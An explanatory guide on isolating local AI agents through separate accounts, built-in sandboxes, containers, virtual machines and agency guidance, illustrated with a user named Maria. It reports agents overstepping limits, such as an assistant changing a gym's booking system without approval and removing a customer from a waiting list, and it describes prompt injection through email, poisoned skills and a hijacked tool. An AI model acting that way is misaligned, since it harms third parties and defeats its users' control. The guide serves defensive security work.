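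Some of the reports are also weak. The user whose home folder disappeared is anonymous, and Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it benefits from alarming stories. The Reddit post about the 48,218 files no longer exists. A logged command is better evidence than an agent's apology, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without knowing why it made a mistake.

In a case from October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system but didn't rule out a role for AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. Because the agent's involvement is in dispute, it's unclear whether a separate account would have prevented the loss.

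These verdicts are all inferences about what would have happened. The one about the home folder is the most certain, because it follows from how macOS interprets `~/` and checks permissions. They all assume that the user would have kept the agent's account restricted. A user who got tired of error messages and shared their whole home folder with that account would still have lost it.

The closest measured comparison concerns approval prompts rather than separate accounts. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese news report, describes an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session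 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result suggests that people who rely on approving each command will miss most of the dangerous ones. The reviewer still let 116 commands through. A separate account could have stopped any of those that needed the user's private files, but not those that deleted the project or used a valid token online.

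## When is a separate account enough, at home and at work?

A separate account is one of six common ways to contain an agent. The others are the sandbox built into many agents, a container, a virtual machine, a spare computer and a rented cloud machine. This is what each one usually shares with Maria's main account, with rough estimates of the effort for someone setting it up for the first time:

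| Arrangement | Her files | Kernel | Network | Credentials | Effort and speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in sandbox in the main account | Often readable, but writable only in the project folder | Shared | Often blocked until she approves | Any in files that the sandbox lets the agent read | A setting or two, full speed |
| Separate account | What she shares, and folders open to every account | Shared | Open, including her home network | Only those she puts there | An hour or two, full speed |
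| Container | Folders she connects | Shared on Linux, usually separate on Windows and macOS | Usually open, but easy to switch off | Only those she passes in | A few hours, nearly full speed, normally Linux programs only |
| Virtual machine | Folders she connects | Separate | Usually open, including her home network | Only those she puts there | Half a day, a slower start, several gigabytes of memory |
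| Spare computer | What she copies to it or shares over the network | Separate | Her home network, unless she keeps it apart | Only those she puts there | The price of the computer, and a second system to update |
| Rented cloud machine | What she uploads | Separate | The internet, but not her home network | Only those she puts there | A monthly fee, a second system to update, and some delay |

A built-in sandbox takes the least work. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes the one in Cursor. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, as sandvault does. On Linux it combines Landlock, which limits the files a process can open, with seccomp, which limits the requests a process can make to the kernel. Commands run without approval unless they need something outside the sandbox, most often the internet. Cursor found that agents in the sandbox stop 40% less often than agents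 outside it. That figure measures convenience, and Cursor didn't publish a comparable one for security.

Everything still runs as Maria in this arrangement, so whatever the sandbox doesn't cover has all her rights. According to *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. Those tools need separate rules, for example to keep them away from SSH keys. In a separate account, the commands and the tools both run under the agent account, so a forgotten rule does less harm. Maria can also turn on the sandbox inside the agent account.

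A container on Linux shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw like Copy Fail can defeat it just as it can defeat a separate account. On Windows and macOS, container programs normally run a small Linux virtual machine, which adds a second kernel.

The settings matter as much as the type of isolation. When OpenClaw runs an agent's commands in a container, the default container has no network access, can't change its own system files and doesn't run as root, according to OpenClaw. But if all of OpenClaw runs in a container, the default is less safe in one respect than an ordinary installation. OpenClaw's *Security* page explains that the ready-made container images accept connections from outside, while an ordinary installation accepts them only from the same computer. Maria would have to set a password or block outside connections herself.

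Similarly, a virtual machine that can open her whole Documents folder protects her thesis less well than a separate account that can't.

### Microsoft's case for a separate machine

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers argued that OpenClaw shouldn't be run on an ordinary home or work computer. They told people with a real reason to try it to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer. They thought most organisations might do best not to install it at all.

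They assume that an attack will eventually succeed. It may also be hard to notice, as in the poisoned skill example, so they put containment and recovery ahead of prevention.

A virtual machine suits that plan better than an account, because it has its own kernel and is easier to restore. Maria can return the whole virtual machine to a saved state without knowing what the malware changed. After an attack on the agent account, she would first have to decide whether the attacker had got beyond that account, and she might guess wrong.

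The researchers set out five minimum rules for anyone who goes ahead:

1. Run the agent in a virtual machine or on a separate computer, and treat that machine as disposable.
2. Give it credentials and data that exist only for its task, and replace the credentials regularly.
3. Check its saved instructions for rules and trusted sources that nobody added on purpose.
4. Back up its working state. In OpenClaw, the folder `.openclaw/workspace/` contains this without the credentials, while a backup of the whole `.openclaw/` folder includes them.
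5. Reinstall regularly, and immediately if anything looks odd.

Only the first rule requires a separate machine. Maria can follow the other four in an agent account. Those four also do more than the first to protect her online accounts, because a stolen token works no matter which machine it came from.

### The case for a separate account

Mark Watson, who wrote the Leanpub chapter about "partial security" in a second Mac account, leaves readers to decide how much security they want. The agents he runs in such an account include Hermes Agent, which runs continuously, like OpenClaw. So he and Microsoft disagree even about the same kind of program.

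The programmer behind sandvault at Code of Honor also chose a separate account, to avoid the overhead of containers and virtual machines. Cursor's developers had similar objections. According to Haugland, virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory, and containers would have limited Mac users to Linux programs. Someone who builds iPhone apps needs Apple's tools, which don't run on Linux.

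Sandvault's author writes that a malicious package enters the software supply chain every six minutes, but gives no source. Such malware usually collects whatever credentials it can open, as the Nx packages did, and a separate account leaves very little for it to collect. To get further, the attacker would need a privilege escalation flaw, which most credential-stealing malware doesn't use because it rarely needs to.

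Another argument for a separate account is that people may not keep using anything stricter. In *Sandboxes and Worktrees*, McQuaid thinks people who want to be productive with agents have two real options: turn off the approval prompts and hope nothing goes wrong, or use some kind of sandbox. He maintains Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs, so a thief with his credentials might be able to tamper with software that many other people install. Even so, he dislikes using Docker on a Mac and describes himself as lazy. If experts insisted on a virtual machine, he might use one, but many people in his position would probably go back to running the agent in their main account. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

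### What they disagree about

The two sides mostly agree about what a separate account does, but they disagree about how likely various attacks are, how much the data is worth, and how much inconvenience is reasonable.

The disagreement is mostly about malware that exploits an unpatched kernel flaw. On a home computer that gets its updates within a day or two, an agent's mistakes and simpler malware are much more common than such malware. A company with 5,000 computers can't assume the same, because some of them will always be behind on updates and a criminal has more to gain from attacking it.

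McQuaid accepts that an agent could leak his code, because most of it is open source. That is a good argument for the open source code, but he also describes keeping his employer's code in the folder he shares with sandvault, and he asks an agent about a project that contains meeting notes and company goals. Leaking any of this could do real harm. A virtual machine wouldn't prevent it, since the agent has to read the notes to answer his questions. The value of the data is therefore more a reason to give the agent less of it than to choose a different kind of isolation.

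How inconvenient a virtual machine is depends a lot on the computer. A virtual machine with 4 gigabytes of memory takes half the memory of an older laptop with 8 gigabytes, and Maria would notice it all day. She would hardly notice it on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes.

In June, Microsoft announced that OpenClaw could run on Windows inside MXC, its kit for containing agents, so the company apparently now accepts OpenClaw on an ordinary computer if it is contained. In the same announcement, Microsoft recommended micro-VMs for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. An OpenClaw installation with add-ons from strangers runs such code, so the February advice still seems right for it.

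### What OpenClaw's developers recommend

OpenClaw's developers treat a separate account and a separate machine as alternatives. They say each gateway, the part of OpenClaw that receives messages and passes them to the agent, should serve one person or one group of people who trust each other. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recommends giving each such group its own operating-system account, computer or rented server.

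This advice is mainly meant to protect users from one another. Anyone who can send messages to an agent can make it use all its tools, so if Maria and her brother share one agent, he can ask it to read her files. Separate accounts with separate gateways prevent this. The advice doesn't settle whether a separate account can contain a malicious add-on, which was Microsoft's concern.

OpenClaw's developers are stricter about an agent that a company team shares. They want it to run on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, in its own account with its own browser profile and logins. They say nobody should sign in to a personal Apple or Google account there. They write that there is "no 'perfectly secure' setup" and suggest starting with the smallest access that works.

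Starting small takes some effort, because by default OpenClaw runs commands on its host computer without asking for approval. The developers chose this default for people who run their own assistant. If Maria installs OpenClaw in her main account and keeps the default, neither an approval prompt nor an account boundary will protect her files from a bad command.

### Four jobs at home

#### A coding experiment

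Maria wants to build a small program that prints seating plans for the choir. The project contains no secrets, but the agent will install packages written by people she has never heard of.

A separate account is enough for this. If a package is malicious, it can take the seating plans and a model key with a low spending limit. She should keep two copies of the project, as she did for the choir website. McQuaid uses a shared folder instead, which is convenient, but he has exempted it from Git's ownership check in his own Git settings.

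In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee describes sandboxes that can each reach only one GitHub repository. The agents sign their changes with a key that only they use, so he can later tell their changes from his own. Maria could do the same, but it is hardly worth the effort for seating plans.

If she programmed for clients, however, a single agent account would let malware from one client's project read another client's code. She could create an account for each client, but clients who pay for confidentiality can reasonably expect the stronger separation of a virtual machine. The programmer zachoverzero, in *How I Sandbox AI Coding Agents*, runs a separate virtual machine for each client and keeps credentials away from the agents.

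#### Sorting copied documents

Maria has 600 scanned letters and receipts with names like `scan0412.pdf`, and wants the agent to rename them by date and sender and sort them into folders.

A separate account is enough here, and a virtual machine would add little. She copies the scans into the project folder and leaves the originals in place. When the agent finishes, she counts the files. If there are 597 instead of 600, she knows to look for the three missing ones before relying on the new folders.

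The remaining risk is that the letters' contents leave the computer. The agent has to send the text of each letter to the model provider to read it, even in a virtual machine. A letter could also contain an injected instruction, though this is unlikely in a hardware shop receipt. Maria can take out the medical letters and bank statements first and sort those herself. If she wants the agent to handle them too, running the model on her own computer and blocking the account's internet access would protect them better than moving the agent to a virtual machine or another computer.

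#### An assistant with access to email

Suppose Maria wants an assistant to read her mail, answer simple questions about rehearsals and book appointments.

Neither a separate account nor anything else in the table is enough for this, because the messages and bookings are in online services. Anyone who knows her address can also send the agent an instruction, without breaking into a website first.

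An AI assistant can do things its user doesn't want even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, discusses an August news report about an assistant that was supposed to book gym classes. It changed the booking system without approval so that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo that. These changes were made on the gym's system, so the assistant's local account made no difference.

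The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review and approve what they do, especially when other people or companies are involved. For most people, the main mailbox isn't low-risk, so Maria should forward the rehearsal questions to a separate mailbox and send the replies herself. The agent account still protects the files on her disk, but most of the protection comes from the limits on the mailbox.

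#### Untrusted add-ons

A friend recommends an OpenClaw skill that finds cheap train tickets. Maria can't read code, and the skill's publisher has no other products.

This is the case that Microsoft's researchers had in mind, and their advice is right for it. She should use a virtual machine or a spare computer:

1. She installs OpenClaw in the virtual machine, turns off shared folders and the shared clipboard, and saves the machine's state.
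2. She gives it a model key with a small limit and no other credentials.
3. She installs the skill and lets it search for tickets.
4. She writes down the result and buys the ticket herself, from her main account.
5. She returns the virtual machine to its saved state and cancels the key.

The virtual machine can normally connect to other devices on her home network, such as a printer or a storage box with the family photos. Many home routers offer a separate guest network, which is easy to use with a spare computer, but a virtual machine normally shares the connection of the computer it runs on. She doesn't need other protections for devices that require a password, but she should check that the storage box requires one.

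A day without problems doesn't show that the skill is safe, since malicious code can be written to run later. If she then adds the skill to an assistant that also reads her mail, the virtual machine no longer helps much, because the skill would have access to the mailbox.

### Permission at work

Maria works for an insurance broker. On her work computer, her employer decides which programs may run and where customer data may go. Even when an agent works correctly in a well-restricted account, it sends whatever it reads to a model provider. If that includes a customer's medical form, the broker may have broken a contract or a privacy law. Maria should first ask her employer whether she may install an agent, which data it may read, and which provider it may use.

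Maria probably can't create the account herself, because many employers give staff standard accounts and only an administrator can create another. If she does have administrator rights, a new local account that the IT department doesn't recognise looks like something an intruder might create. The IT department should create the account, choose its permissions, and record who is responsible for it and when to delete it. If they refuse, the built-in sandbox is a poor way around that, since it runs the agent with all of Maria's access to the company's systems.

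### Internal sites and shared drives

A local account exists only on one computer, so it might seem to have no access to the company's other systems. A well-protected server will indeed refuse it, because the server doesn't know the account. But several common arrangements let it in:

- **Sites that trust the network.** Some companies have internal pages that anyone inside the network can open without a password, such as a staff directory or an old wiki. The agent account is inside the network too.
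- **The VPN.** This is an encrypted connection to the company's network for people working elsewhere. It often serves the whole computer, so when Maria connects, the agent account may be connected as well.
- **Open shared drives.** The letter for a network drive, such as `S:`, normally appears only in the session that connected it. The agent can still try the drive's full address, such as `\\server\shared`, and some servers accept guests.
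- **Matching passwords.** A Windows server may accept a local account if the server has an account with the same name and password. This can happen when someone reuses a standard password for several machines.

The IT department can test what the agent account can reach on the company network by opening a few internal pages from it and typing the addresses of the shared drives. The reliable fix is to make the servers require a login for anything confidential. A firewall rule that limits the agent account to a proxy also helps, as does running the agent on a separate machine with no network route to the company's servers.

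### Telling the agent's actions from Maria's

A separate account also makes the computer's records more useful. Security software for companies usually logs every program that starts. For example, the searches Microsoft published for finding OpenClaw on company computers return the time, computer, account name, program and full command.

Suppose the log contains a command that copied 4,000 customer records to a new folder at 14:07. If the agent runs in Maria's account, the log lists the user as `maria`, and she may have trouble showing that she was in a meeting and hadn't asked for this. If the agent has its own account, the log lists the user as `agent`, and the IT department can disable that account and revoke its credentials while Maria keeps working.

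With MXC's session isolation, Windows does this automatically. It gives the session either a local identity or one from the company's central directory, and Microsoft says Windows attributes everything the session does to that identity.

The account name in the log doesn't show whether the agent followed Maria's request or an instruction hidden in a document. To find out, somebody has to read the agent's record of the conversation. OpenClaw keeps that record in its own home folder, where a malicious program in the account could change it. If Maria runs a script that the agent wrote, the log shows her name. Online services record the owner of the token, so if she lends the agent hers, their logs also show her name, even if the agent has a separate local account.

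### The guidance from six agencies

On May 1, 2026, six government cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA and the National Security Agency) published joint advice on agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is written for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies.

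The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since it may be possible to simplify or drop the task. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency.

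Much of the detailed advice resembles the reasons for a separate account:

- **Least privilege.** An agent should keep its access only for as long as the task takes, and should never be able to change its own privileges.
- **A separate identity.** Each agent should be a "distinct principal", a term that Saltzer and Schroeder would have recognised. It should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and the organisation should keep a list of approved agents and refuse all others.
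- **Isolation.** Organisations should keep high-risk agents apart from other systems and from each other, and agents shouldn't be able to write to logs.
- **Human approval.** A person should approve actions that do a lot of damage if they go wrong, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions these are, and shouldn't leave that to the agent.
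- **Gradual introduction.** An agent should start with little access and get more only after tests show that it works safely. The organisation should be ready to take access away again.

A local agent account only partly meets these recommendations. It limits the agent's access to files, and because it's a standard account, the agent can't alter the operating system's own logs. But other servers don't recognize the account's name and password, so the company can't use it to verify the agent's identity across its systems. The account also can't make the agent get approval before using a valid token.

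In one of the agencies' invented examples, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install updates on the staff's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. A standard account would have protected the logs, but the agent couldn't have used it to install updates. The company needs to give the agent a way to install approved updates and nothing more.

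In the other example, a purchasing agent has wide access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to be doing its usual work. A separate identity doesn't help much by itself, since the attacker is using it. Narrower permissions and a person who approves payments would have stopped the fraud or made it much smaller.

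The agencies list dozens of practices, more than a small company could follow, but don't rank them, give their costs, or measure how much each one helps. A broker with 20 employees would do well to start with the first rule, about low-risk tasks, because it makes many of the others less urgent.

### Agent 365, Entra and Intune

Microsoft sells tools that do some of this centrally. Entra manages identities and logins, Intune manages an organisation's computers, and Defender detects attacks. Agent 365 builds on these to list and control an organisation's agents. It costs $15 a month for each person who uses or manages agents, and is also included in a larger package, Microsoft 365 E7 (Microsoft, 2026). If six of the broker's 20 employees use agents, the broker would pay $90 a month for Agent 365 alone.

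For agents that run on employees' own computers, the tools add the following:

| Tool | What it adds | Status when announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entra | Limits an agent's connections to approved sites, filters risky file transfers and helps block malicious prompts | General release, May 2026 |
| Defender and Intune | Find OpenClaw on Windows computers and block common ways of running it | Early access programme, May 2026 |
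| Defender | Shows which identities and cloud resources an agent can reach, and blocks coding agents that behave maliciously | Preview planned for June 2026 |
| Intune with MXC | Requires agents to run in MXC, with rules about which files they may open | Announced in June 2026, while MXC was in preview |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Runs the agent on a rented Windows machine that Intune manages | General release by June 2026 |

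The main limitation of a local account is that other company systems don't recognise it. If the agent has an identity in Entra, systems that use Entra can give it different rights from Maria's and record its actions under its own name. The IT department can also disable that identity everywhere at once, whereas deleting a local account affects only one computer.

The detection tools are less complete. They first covered OpenClaw, and Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Blocking the "common ways" of running a program leaves uncommon ones available. An employee who wants to hide an agent may well succeed, which is one reason for an employer to offer a permitted way to use one. These are Microsoft's descriptions of its own products, and independent tests would be more convincing.

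Microsoft presents the rented Windows machine as suitable for companies that run many agents. It is completely separate from the employee's computer, and the company can discard it if an attacker takes it over. The company still has to limit what the agent can reach from there, because the attacker would also get any logins on the machine, such as one for the customer database.

A small broker may not need any of these products. If Maria wants an agent to reformat public brochures, a local account that the IT department has created and tested is probably enough, provided the project folder contains no customer data and the agent can access only approved sites. If she wants it to work on customers' claims, the agencies advise against using an agent at all for now, and that advice applies even with a stronger sandbox.
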